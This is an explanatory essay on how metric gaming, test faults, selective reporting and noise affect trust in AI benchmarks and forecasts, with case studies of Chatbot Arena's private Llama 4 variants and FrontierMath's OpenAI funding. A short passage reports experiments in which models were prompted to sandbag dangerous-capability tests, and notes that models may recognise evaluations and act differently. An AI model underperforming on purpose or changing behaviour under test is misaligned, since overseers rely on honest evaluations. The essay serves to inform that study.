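# How metric gaming and evaluation design affect trust in AI benchmarks and forecasts

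## What a score or a forecast stands for, and how it can mislead

An AI benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Developers and researchers use benchmarks to compare AI models and track progress. A probabilistic forecast is the probability a forecaster gives to an event happening by some date, and a forecaster's record is a collection of many such forecasts alongside what happened. In both cases, people use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for something they cannot observe directly, such as what a model can do or how far to trust a forecaster's judgement.

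These proxies can affect both spending and regulation. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on one benchmark, ARC-AGI. It also cites the European Union's AI Act, which uses benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks.

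### From answers to a score

The makers of a benchmark write or collect questions and pair each one with a reference answer or a check, such as a program that runs the code a model writes. A harness, the software around the model during a test, gives the model the questions along with prompts, tools and memory. A grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, decides whether each answer counts as correct. The score is usually the share of correct answers, so 140 out of 200 gives 70%.

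All of this involves choices that can change the score while the model stays the same. Even small changes to a prompt's wording or formatting can have significant effects, according to work that Eriksson and colleagues cite. A score of 70% therefore describes how a model performed with a particular harness and grader.

Using the score to support a claim about ability requires two inferences. The first is from performance on the 200 questions to performance on all the questions of that kind the makers might have asked, which ordinary statistics can estimate. The second is from performance on questions of that kind to the ability named in the benchmark's title. No formula helps with this second inference, which depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures.

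The review describes a medical imaging model that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that it was detecting chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition, which appeared in most of the positive images. Performance dropped by over 20% without the images that contained drains. Professional exams raise a similar but milder concern. Narayanan and Kapoor, whom the review also cites, object that lawyers do not spend their days answering bar-exam questions, and that such exams give most weight to what language models do well.

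### Scoring a forecast

Events given an 80% chance should fail to happen about one time in five, so a single failure does not make the forecaster wrong. Skill can be judged only over many forecasts. Someone must first decide how each question came out, using stated criteria, which forecasters call resolution. The outcome $x$ is then 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed what became the standard score while working at the US Weather Bureau. In its usual modern form, the Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities $p$ and the outcomes:

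$$B=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-x_i)^2$$

Lower Brier scores are better. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who is certain and wrong every time gets 1. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance to an event that happens, and 60% and 10% to two events that don't. The squared errors are 0.04, 0.36 and 0.01, which average about 0.14. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

Brier's original version adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome, so on yes-or-no questions it gives twice the modern figure. His worked example has ten actual rain forecasts, which scored 0.19 on his scale, or 0.095 on the modern one. It rained on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who couldn't tell one day from another and said 30% every time would have scored 0.42, or 0.21 on the modern scale. A Brier score needs to be compared with a baseline like this, because a low score may only mean that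 the questions were easy. For events that happen one time in twenty, a constant forecast of 5% takes no insight and scores below 0.05 on the modern scale.

Brier worried about forecasters "playing the system" by studying the scoring rule instead of the weather. He proposed what statisticians now call a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe.

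### Goodhart's law

The general form of Brier's worry is known as Goodhart's law, which comes from monetary policy. Around 1970 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, helped to estimate how much money people in Britain would hold at given income and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank used it as one argument for lifting direct controls on bank lending. Within a couple of years it had broken down. Goodhart later noticed that similar relationships had failed in most developed countries, and that the worst failure almost always involved the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. He proposed the law half-jokingly in a footnote to a 1975 conference paper, writing that a reliable pattern in the data "will tend to collapse" once the authorities use it to control the economy.

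The most quoted version of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. In *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which is about the audit of British universities, she wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (p. 308, according to FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart's Law*). Taken literally, this is too strong, since exam results have been targets for generations and still carry some information about who has learned the subject. It is safer to say that a measure tends to lose value as a measure once people optimise for it, and that how much it loses depends on the mechanism.

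*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together. One of them, regressional Goodhart, can occur without anyone changing their behaviour. A proxy contains some noise, so selecting the highest scorers also selects for luck. For example, the student with the top score on one exam will, on average, do a little worse on the next.

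In extremal Goodhart, selection leads into a range where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Bar-exam marks may track legal skill among human graduates but be a poor guide to the legal skill of a language model that gets nearly every question right. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they act on, compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply.

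Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the proxy, or something correlated with it, in a way that does not affect the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of optimising a language model against an automated judge of its answers, gives answer length as an example. If informative answers tend to be long, the judge may learn to reward length, and selecting for high scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

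Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own goals, such as a developer who wants an impressive launch and trains a model on copies of the test questions. In their essay *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (summer 2026), Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco compare this risk with the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company's engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests and changed how the car ran during them. They add that a model might adapt to test conditions without being told to. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set aside adversarial effects because the models in its experiments were too weak to manipulate their judge. By 2026, Gasser and colleagues could cite direct evidence that leading models sometimes recognise an evaluation, which is not itself cheating but removes one obstacle to it.

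### The regressional case in numbers

Manheim and Garrabrant model the regressional case as a goal plus normally distributed noise. Write a model's score as $S = A + N$, where $A$ is its ability and $N$ is independent noise that averages zero. If ability is also normally distributed, with mean $\mu$, the expected ability of a model that scores $s$ is

$$E[A\mid S=s]=\mu+\frac{\sigma_A^2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_N^2}\,(s-\mu)$$

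where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_N^2$ are the variances of ability and noise. When the two are equal the fraction is one half, and a top scorer's expected lead in ability is half its lead in score.

Suppose the average model scores 60, ability and noise each have a standard deviation of 10 points, and one model scores 80. The best estimate of its ability is 70. An ability of 70 with ten points of luck is about 2.7 times as likely as an ability of 80 with no luck, because two moderate deviations together are more likely than one large one. The luck would not carry over to a fresh test of the same kind, so the model should score around 70 there, even if nobody cheated and the questions are sound. If the variance of the noise were only a quarter of the variance of ability, the model should keep four fifths of its 20-point lead over the average, or 16 points.

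*Embedded Agency* calls this the form of Goodhart's law that seems easiest to beat, because Bayes' rule can correct for it. But the correction requires an estimate of the noise, which many benchmark publishers do not provide.

How much to discount a high score also depends on the shape of the noise. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same model, a goal plus a discrepancy, and finds only a weak form of the law when the discrepancy is normally distributed. A higher score then still indicates more of the goal, but less than the score suggests. If the discrepancy has heavy tails, enormous errors are rare but not negligible. When those tails follow a power law and are thicker than the tails of the goal, the correlation between score and goal turns negative among the very top scores. A leaked answer key causes roughly this kind of error. Few models will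 have seen it, but those that have may gain thirty points and fill the top places whatever their ability, so halving their lead would be far too small a correction.

### Four sources of error

A published number can mislead for at least four reasons: optimisation for the score, a fault in the test, selective reporting, or statistical noise. Critics often blame gaming, which means raising a score by means that do not raise what the score is meant to measure, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. Each cause needs its own check, and the wrong check can give false reassurance. For example, running a test a hundred times averages out noise but does not correct for a leaked answer, and keeping the questions secret prevents leaks but does not fix a wrong answer key. Identifying the cause also matters for fairness, because only some of these errors imply misconduct.

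Optimisation for the score ranges from ordinary practice on similar problems to training on the test itself. Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, is only sometimes a form of this, because developers train on huge quantities of web text and can take in a public benchmark by accident. Deliberate and accidental contamination produce the same symptoms. Eriksson and colleagues recount that in 2023 Narayanan and Kapoor gave GPT-4 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site. It regularly solved easy problems added before 5 September 2021 but none of the easy ones added later. Evaluators can check for contamination by using questions newer than the training data, or a held-out set of questions kept from the developers whose models are tested.

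Gasser and colleagues doubt that this is enough. They think every metric becomes less reliable under enough pressure, and that replacing a benchmark that no longer works with a harder one only delays the problem. Their evidence is good for public tests but weaker for private ones. It includes OpenAI's disclosure that several standard benchmarks had inadvertently got into GPT-4's training data. Optimisation can also lower a score. The review describes 2024 experiments in which researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities while maintaining their performance on harmless ones, a practice called sandbagging. A developer who wanted to avoid regulation would have a motive to do this.

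Whoever built a test is responsible for its faults, which are not evidence about the honesty of the developers whose models were tested. The answer key may be wrong, a question may be ambiguous, the grader may reject correct solutions, or the whole test may lack construct validity, as the X-ray images did. Such faults can lower scores as easily as raise them. To find them, people have to read the questions and the graders' decisions one at a time.

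Selective reporting means publishing only some of the results obtained, usually the better ones. It can mislead readers even when every published figure is accurate. For example, a developer may try many versions of a model and announce only the best, or a pundit may recall only the predictions that came true. Outsiders can't detect this from the published results alone. They need to know how many attempts there were and how each came out, which for forecasts requires a complete, dated record. Whether the omission is misconduct depends largely on what the publisher let readers believe.

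A model that answers 140 of 200 questions correctly scores 70%, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points. That result is compatible with a range of roughly 64% to 76%, so a rival that scores 73% isn't clearly better. More questions and repeated runs narrow the range. Some statistical noise is unavoidable, but publishers can be blamed for leaving out the range.

### How common the faults are

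The review by Eriksson and colleagues is the broadest survey of such complaints. It covers about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024, more than half of them from 2023 or later, and sorts the criticism into nine areas, including poor documentation of data, weak construct validity, commercial pressure and gaming. The October 2025 version gives the number of publications as about 110.

Reuel and colleagues examined 24 leading language-model benchmarks and found that only four came with scripts for replicating the results, while no more than ten had repeated their evaluations or reported statistical significance. Zhang and colleagues looked at 30 models in October 2024 and found that the developers of nine had reported how much their training data overlapped with the tests. These counts show how often information is missing. A benchmark without a replication script may still be sound, and a developer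 who doesn't report overlap may have none, but an outsider cannot tell.

The review's method could not establish what share of benchmarks is faulty. The reviewers began with well-cited papers critical of benchmarks, followed citations in both directions, and kept only work mainly about the shortcomings of benchmarks. That is a sensible way to collect the kinds of faults benchmarks can have, but estimating the share that are faulty would require rechecking the questions in a sample of benchmarks chosen without regard to reputation.

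## Private testing on Chatbot Arena and the Llama 4 entry

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site then reveals the models' names. Researchers from several universities launched it in May 2023, and by the spring of 2025 it had collected about 3 million votes. The project grew into a company, first called LMArena and now Arena.

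Because visitors to Chatbot Arena write the questions, there is no answer key that could leak or contain errors. The ranking measures which answers visitors prefer, and people use it as a proxy for which model is best. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in April 2025 that billions of dollars of investment depended on the scores, and some prediction markets pay out based on which company ranks first.

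### From votes to ratings

Counting each model's wins would be unfair to models that happened to face strong opponents. The Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, to estimate ratings for all the models from all the votes together. The model assumes that the chance of $i$ beating $j$ depends only on the gap between their ratings $R_i$ and $R_j$. On the Arena's scale,

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_j-R_i)/400}}$$

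Models with equal ratings each win half the time. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of votes, and a lead of 400 points to about 91%. Fitting the rating model means finding the ratings that make the observed votes most probable.

Suppose model A wins 64 of 100 votes against B, and B wins 64 of 100 against C. The fit puts A 100 points above B and B 100 points above C, so it predicts that A would win 76% of votes against C, even if visitors have never compared the two. That prediction is reliable only if one number per model is enough. If A is better at code and C is better at Russian, A's share of the votes depends on what visitors ask.

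Ratings are also noisy. A vote between two equal models is like a coin toss, and $n$ such votes give a standard error of roughly $347/\sqrt{n}$ points, or about 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000. The Arena publishes an interval around each rating and uses it in the ranking, so a model drops one place only for each rival that is clearly better.

### The Llama 4 entry

Meta released the first Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025. In its announcement, Meta reported an Arena score of 1417 for one of them, Maverick, which put it in second place. Meta also said that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version". People who downloaded Maverick got a different model. Users soon noticed that the Arena entry wrote long, chatty answers full of emojis and that the public version did not.

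The Arena's operators published more than 2,000 of the entry's battles, each a comparison with its vote, for public review. They said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. They then added the public version, which TechCrunch found in 32nd place on 11 April.

Both ratings may have been accurate. The problem was that readers took one model's score as another's, which could happen without any fake votes and which more votes would not have fixed. Meta had disclosed the difference, but it did so where few readers would look and did not explain why it mattered.

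Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained Llama 4 on test questions. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, until recently Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit", and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. LeCun's admission concerns the choice of model for each test and does not support the rumour. He was senior enough to know, though he did not run the team that built Llama 4 and had since left to start his own company.

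### Twenty-seven private variants

At the end of April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study of the Arena that later appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Several of them worked at Cohere, whose models the Arena ranks. This gave them access to data that outsiders lack and a commercial interest in how the Arena treats smaller companies. The study used about 2 million battles and leaderboard records for 243 models from 42 providers.

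Companies could test unreleased models on the Arena under code names and withdraw any whose results they didn't want to publish. These models were missing from the public datasets. To find them, Singh and colleagues ran a script from January to March 2025 that visited the site about 150 times a day and asked the two models it was shown who they were. The Arena discards votes where a model reveals its identity, so the script should not have affected the ratings.

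The script found 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, with names such as "kronus" and "deep-inertia". It found ten from Google, seven from Amazon and none from academic laboratories. A smaller search of the Arena's separate leaderboard for image tasks found another 16 from Meta.

Asking a model who made it is a rough way to identify its developer. Some of the Arena's own experimental systems answered that they were ChatGPT. But of the 27 variants attributed to Meta, 20 named Meta or Llama at least eight times each, and the other seven did so between one and four times. A small error in the count would not change the overall finding. The Arena did not dispute the count, and said it had helped Meta with pre-release testing as it had helped many other companies.

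The Arena did dispute the charge of favouritism. Singh and colleagues had described an unstated policy that let a few preferred providers test many variants at once. The Arena replied that its rules on unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024, that any provider could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that large laboratories submitted more because they built more. It added that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January, more than OpenAI or xAI. At least some of those nine were part of the study's own experiments, and Cohere had never tested a private variant before those experiments.

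Both sides have a point. The rules for testing an unreleased model were public, but in the same reply the Arena promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that all providers may test multiple variants. So a small laboratory might have read the rules without learning that it could test ten variants. The study doesn't show that the Arena turned any provider away.

### What the best of many tries is worth

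The most technical part of the dispute concerns how much a company gains by testing $N$ variants and publishing the one with the highest score. Suppose the measured scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $N$ falls below a value $x$ only if all $N$ do, which has probability $F(x)^N$, where $F(x)$ is the probability for a single variant. From this one can work out the average of the best score:

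$$E[\text{best of }N]=\mu+c_N\,\sigma$$

The constant $c_N$ is about 1.54 for 10 variants, 1.87 for 20 and 2.25 for 50. It grows slowly, so a company gets most of the benefit from its first few tries. The benefit otherwise depends on $\sigma$, and the two sides differ over $\sigma$.

The first version of the study included a simulated gain of 100 points or more. The Arena objected that the simulation had nothing to do with the Arena. Singh and colleagues had drawn random numbers around 1200 with a variance they chose, and that choice determined the size of the gain. The Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in.

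The second version of the preprint gives two inconsistent figures. A summary box reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, while the main text and appendix report about 50 points from 20. The second figure is the one to use because it comes from the simulation the paper describes, while the first appears to be left over from the earlier draft. Neither figure is in the NeurIPS abstract or the conference slides, which make the general claim of bias without quantifying it.

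Dividing each gain by its constant shows what the two sides assumed:

- The Arena's 11 points from 50 tests imply a spread of about 5 points between measured scores.
- The study's 50 points from 20 tests imply a spread of about 27.
- The abandoned 100 points from 10 tests would need a spread of about 65.

A spread of 5 points is close to the 6.3 points that voting noise alone produces after 3,000 votes, so the Arena was considering equally good variants, where picking the top scorer selects only for luck. A spread of 27 points is far more than noise can explain at that number of votes, so the study must have assumed that the variants really differ. Its appendix explicitly includes separate terms for noise and true differences.

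The appendix also overstates the gain somewhat. It replaces $c_N$ with $\sqrt{2\ln N}$, an approximation that works for very large $N$ but gives 2.45 instead of 1.87 for 20 variants. In the appendix's example, which has a 20-point spread in true ratings, the approximation gives a gain of about 51 points and the exact constant gives 39.

### Luck fades but a good fit lasts

A private variant can come out on top because it was lucky or because Arena voters really do prefer it. The formula for regressional Goodhart divides the winner's lead between the two, with a variant's true rating in the place of ability. This is how it works out for the best of 20 variants with 3,000 votes each:

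| Spread of true ratings | Expected lead of the winner | Part that fades | Part that lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 12 points | 12 | 0 |
| 5 points | 15 points | 9 | 6 |
| 20 points | 39 points | 4 | 36 |
| 26 points | 50 points | 3 | 47 |

Rounding accounts for the third row. The top row represents the Arena's case, and the bottom row is roughly the study's. In the Arena's case, new votes solve the problem gradually. If an entry starts with 3,000 votes and a score that is 11 points too high by luck, another 3,000 votes reduce the average excess to 5.5 points, provided the old votes still count. By then, the company may already have launched the model and received press coverage.

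In the study's case, fresh votes change very little because voters keep preferring the same variant. The Arena considers this the right outcome, arguing that any sizable gain "has to come from substantial model improvements" and that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. That is fair if "best" means the model Arena visitors like most. It is less convincing as a claim about general quality, because voters may be responding to length or friendliness, which would make this a case of causal Goodhart.

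The experimental Maverick, for example, presumably had a real lead over the public version, in that voters preferred its answers, and another 10,000 votes would have confirmed it. But people who downloaded the public version did not get the model that was ranked, and those who wanted short, correct answers might not have wanted that model anyway.

Even when selection finds a model that is better in every way, the comparison with other companies can mislead. Singh and colleagues simulated two families of models and found that the weaker family could end up ahead if it tested several variants and the stronger family entered only one. The ranking of the two published models would then be correct, but it would be wrong to read it as a ranking of the two companies' models in general.

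The Arena has private results that would show how much real variants differ, but it did not include them in its reply. Singh and colleagues could see which variants were on the site but not their final scores, so they ran two small experiments.

### Two copies of the same model

In March 2025, researchers entered two copies of Aya Vision 8B, a Cohere model that handles images and text, without telling Chatbot Arena that the copies were identical. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. The researchers called this a conservative estimate of what a second submission can gain.

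The Arena objected that the confidence intervals overlapped and that the first version of the study had left them out, although the Arena had supplied them. The objection is sound. The revised paper gives intervals of about 21 points either way. If these are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, and the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 15. Chance could therefore easily produce a 17-point gap, since the scores of two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average. Under the Arena's formula, a model with a 17-point lead would be expected to win 52.4% of votes.

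The experiment does show that entering a second copy of a model creates a small bias. With this much noise, the higher of two identical copies' scores will be about 6 points too high on average. The bias would be even smaller for a text model with many more votes.

The second experiment gets less attention but is more informative. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, both candidates for release. The versions scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Their confidence intervals also overlap slightly, but overlap is a poor test of whether two scores differ. The 38-point gap is about 2.2 times its standard error. If the versions were equally strong, a gap at least that large would occur about 3% of the time.

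Taken at face value, that pair suggests a spread of true ratings of around 24 points, close to what the study's simulation needs. But two variants of one image model from one company are very little evidence. Another pair might have differed by 5 points, and a laboratory testing 27 versions of a text model could have had a much narrower or wider range to choose from.

### Who gets the data

Private testing also gives companies data, because a company that serves its own model to the Arena sees every prompt visitors send to that model. The more battles the model enters, the more examples the company gets of what voters ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had received 29.7% combined.

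Part of the gap comes from how often the site shows each model. On some days a single Google or OpenAI model appeared in 34% of the script's battles, while no model from Reka, a small start-up, or the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, appeared in more than about 3%. These are the highest values from daily samples of 100 to 200 battles, so chance inflates them, as it does the best of many scores. The difference is still too large for chance to explain.

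The Arena replied that it deliberately shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that the largest laboratories often have several of them. It also corrected the study's first version, which gave open-source models a share of 8.8% but left out open-weight models such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. The Arena reported a share of 40.9% for open models. The revised paper counts open-weight models as a separate group. The correction weakens the claim that open models hardly appear on the Arena, but it doesn't affect the estimate that two companies received about two fifths of the data.

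The data are an advantage only to the extent that one month's prompts resemble the next month's. Singh and colleagues checked 197,217 conversations that had reached Cohere's models through the Arena. They found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January, or 9% including near-copies. The Arena is still much harder to memorise than a fixed test.

### The fine-tuning experiment

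To test how much training on Arena data could help a model, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters, varying only the share of training examples that came from Arena battles (0%, 30% or 70%). Each version then answered the 500 prompts of ArenaHard, a test that the Arena's researchers built from difficult user prompts. GPT-4o compared the answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model of similar size.

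The version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, while the two trained with it won 42.7% and 49.9%. The study's original abstract presented the increase from 23.5% to 49.9% as a 112% gain "on the arena distribution". On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, the three versions scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. Singh and colleagues concluded that training on Arena data had made the model better at Arena-style questions but not better in general.

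The Arena objected that ArenaHard differs from the Arena because it uses a fixed set of 500 questions and a language model as judge instead of human voters. Singh and colleagues point to a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and the Arena's rankings. That correlation comes from models that companies built for general use, and it may not hold for a model trained to do well on this kind of prompt. If ArenaHard win rates did carry over to the Arena, an increase from 23.5% to 49.9% would be worth about 200 Arena points, which nobody in the dispute claims. The NeurIPS abstract uses narrower wording, in line with the Arena's objection, and describes the 112% as a gain on ArenaHard.

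The MMLU result also doesn't establish that the gain was only a matter of style. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and training on conversations was never likely to add much of that. Real people wrote the Arena's prompts, so a model that learns to answer them better may well be more useful to people like them. Showing that only style improved would require a different test of helpfulness in conversation, with human judges and other users. The experiment does make it plausible that a company with a fifth of the Arena's data could use it to climb the ranking.

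### Retired models

The Arena cannot keep showing every old model, so it retires some from battles. Its code listed 47 retired models, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 models had almost stopped appearing between early March and late April 2025. Overall, 80% of proprietary models were either listed as retired or had almost stopped appearing, compared with 88% of open-weight and 89% of open-source models. The difference is fairly small, and the larger complaint was that the Arena had announced so few of the removals.

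Retiring a model can also affect the ratings of the models that remain. The Bradley-Terry model treats all votes as if they came from the same mix of prompts, but that mix has changed. English prompts fell from over 80% of the total in April 2023 to nearly 50% in January 2025. A model that left early keeps a rating based on the old mix, and its past battles still affect the ratings of the models it played. In a simulation with four invented models and two kinds of task, removing one model halfway through changed the final order. The simulation's win rates were chosen to make the effect visible, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how large it is on the Arena.

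### What the Arena changed

In its reply, the Arena said it would make three changes, all of which appear in some form in its policy dated 8 September (LMArena, 2025). The policy now states explicitly that every provider may test multiple variants before release. There is a public list of retired models. A model that visitors tested anonymously carries a "preliminary" score until enough new votes arrive after its release.

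The rule on preliminary scores is broader than the original plan, which covered only companies that had tested more than ten models in parallel. It is also vaguer, because the plan specified 2,000 fresh votes and the policy requires only "enough". Fresh votes correct well for luck, but they cannot correct for a variant that won because it suited the voters, since they come from the same kind of voter.

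Another rule limits the leaderboard to publicly available models, which addresses the confusion over Maverick more directly. Providers can still do some tuning through their choice of system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the visitor's question).

The Arena did not adopt the study's main recommendations. Singh and colleagues wanted it to ban the withdrawal of scores, publish the result of every variant and limit how many variants a provider may test. Cohere suggested a maximum of three at a time. Under the September policy, a provider can still withdraw a variant. The Arena shares the results of private tests only with the provider, along with conversation data to help it improve the model. Readers who see a new model in first place therefore cannot tell whether it was the company's only attempt or the best of thirty.

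### Selling evaluations to the companies it ranks

The Arena began as an academic project and is now a business. In September 2025 it started selling evaluations to companies, including the laboratories whose models it ranks. TechCrunch reported in January 2026 that investors had put in $150 million at a $1.7 billion valuation, and that the evaluation service had annualized revenue of about $30 million.

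When LMArena's founders announced the company in April 2025, they promised that the leaderboard would not favour or disfavour any provider. The design partly supports that promise. Visitors vote without knowing which model is which, so a customer cannot buy their votes. LMArena also reweights the votes when computing ratings, so showing one model more often should not by itself raise its score.

Payment could affect decisions the company makes itself, such as how many private variants it has capacity to test for each provider and how much conversation data it shares. *The Leaderboard Illusion* has no evidence either way, because its data end in April 2025, before the paid service existed. Outsiders could check for favouritism if the Arena regularly published the number of private variants and battles for each provider. Singh and colleagues asked for this, but the September policy does not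 require it.

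## FrontierMath, a mathematics test paid for by a company it scores

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a research institute, announced in November 2024 and uses to compare AI models. Unlike Chatbot Arena, it has an answer key, so its scores don't depend on voters' tastes. Expert mathematicians wrote the problems, and Epoch keeps nearly all of them unpublished so that the answers don't end up in training data.

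FrontierMath had 350 problems by July 2025. The 300 in Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate problems to exploratory problems for advanced graduate students, and the 50 in Tier 4 are at research level. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, and the hardest take days. Epoch published twelve problems as samples and scored models on the other 290 in Tiers 1 to 3 and 48 in Tier 4.

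### How a program checks the answers

A program does the grading, so every problem must have an answer that a program can compare with the key. The answer is often a whole number and sometimes a formula or another exact object. The model reasons in text, can run Python code, and submits a short Python function that returns its answer. It gets one point for a match and nothing otherwise. The model is also prompted to explain its reasoning, but the explanation doesn't affect the score.

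Professional mathematicians spend much of their effort on proofs, which FrontierMath does not check. In *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a March 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong, a former olympiad medallist describes trying OpenAI's o3-mini on problems from a Hungarian school competition, many of which require proofs. The model did somewhat worse than the medallist had in ninth grade, although OpenAI had reported that it solved 32% of FrontierMath. The essay suggests that problems with numerical answers tend to reward careful calculation with familiar ideas. A mathematician who had written problems for FrontierMath commented that its problems also varied greatly in how easily a model could guess the answer.

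The essay relied on the ordinary chat version of o3-mini, with less computation than OpenAI had used, so the comparison is rough. But Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, had also been misled. When OpenAI announced a score of 25% for a larger model, o3, he expected that model to win an easy gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Glazer was the test's main developer and still misjudged what 25% implied about other mathematics, so newspaper readers were unlikely to judge it correctly.

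### What OpenAI paid for

Nat Friedman, a technology investor, funded a pilot of FrontierMath. Epoch AI then approached several possible funders and reached an agreement with OpenAI. Epoch's January 2025 statement, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, gives the terms. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It could see the problems and their solutions, except for a planned holdout of 50 problems, for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch may test any company's models and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

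OpenAI could therefore run the test on its own models at any time, which Google and Anthropic could not do. A LessWrong commenter guessed from Epoch's job advertisements that FrontierMath cost between $400,000 and $2 million. A cost in that range might explain why a research institute would look for a sponsor.

Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but received permission only shortly before OpenAI unveiled o3 on 20 December. The first four versions of the FrontierMath paper did not mention OpenAI. The fifth, dated 20 December, thanked the company for its "support in creating the benchmark" but left out who owned the problems and who could see them.

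Those details came out a month later, after a LessWrong post titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. According to the post, Epoch had asked contributors to sign confidentiality agreements and to avoid discussing the problems by email, to keep them from leaking. Many contributors did not know that OpenAI, whose models Epoch would test, was paying for the work.

Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied under the post that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the funding source or OpenAI's access to the data. Epoch had told some contributors, but not others, that an AI laboratory was paying, and had not named it. Besiroglu called this a mistake and said Epoch should have made openness with contributors a non-negotiable condition of the deal.

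Epoch said in its formal statement that its agreement with OpenAI did not prevent it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. The contract therefore explains why contributors were not told OpenAI's name, but Epoch alone was responsible for not telling many of them that any AI company was involved. Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to publish both without being asked.

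*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) argues that the deal "undermines the necessary conditions for meaningful and trustworthy benchmarking practices". This is a fair criticism of the secrecy, but it goes too far as a criticism of the funding, because a sponsor cannot inflate its score with solutions it has never seen. But OpenAI announced its headline result before the holdout was ready. Besiroglu's reply referred to the holdout as though it already existed, while Glazer wrote at about the same time that Epoch was still developing it.

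### An agreement not to train

Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. Contributors and other readers objected that nobody outside the company could check this, and that training was not the only concern. A laboratory with the full test can run it on dozens of experimental models and keep whichever changes raise the score, even if the problems never enter the training data. Private testing on the Arena similarly lets a company choose the variant that voters like.

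OpenAI's side said that the company had not trained on FrontierMath data, or on data inspired by it, and had not used the benchmark to guide the development of o3 or its predecessor o1. Glazer believed that the o3 score was legitimate but said Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test.

### The two scores for o3

In the December demonstration, o3 scored slightly over 25% on a test where earlier models had scored less than 2%, as Fortune (2025) reported. In April 2025, Epoch tested the o3 model that OpenAI had released to the public, and it scored about 10%.

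OpenAI's December results had included a lower figure that matched Epoch's, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. Glazer noted that the announcements of o3 and o3-mini each contained two very different scores, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more. Publicity for o3 used the higher score. Epoch found a similar gap for o3-mini, which scored 11% in Epoch's run, compared with OpenAI's 32%.

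Statistical noise is too small to explain the difference. With 25% on 180 problems and 10% on 290, the 15-point gap is about four times its standard error. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a better harness, more computation or an earlier set of 180 problems. Others pointed out that the released model was not the one OpenAI had demonstrated. Each of these explanations, and the suspicion of unfair access, leads to a different prediction:

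| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| A different model | The December model also beats the released one on unrelated tests |
| More computation or a better harness | The same model gains a lot when it gets a larger budget |
| A different set of problems | The released model does much better on the earlier 180 problems |
| Unfair access | OpenAI's models do unusually well on problems whose solutions the company has |

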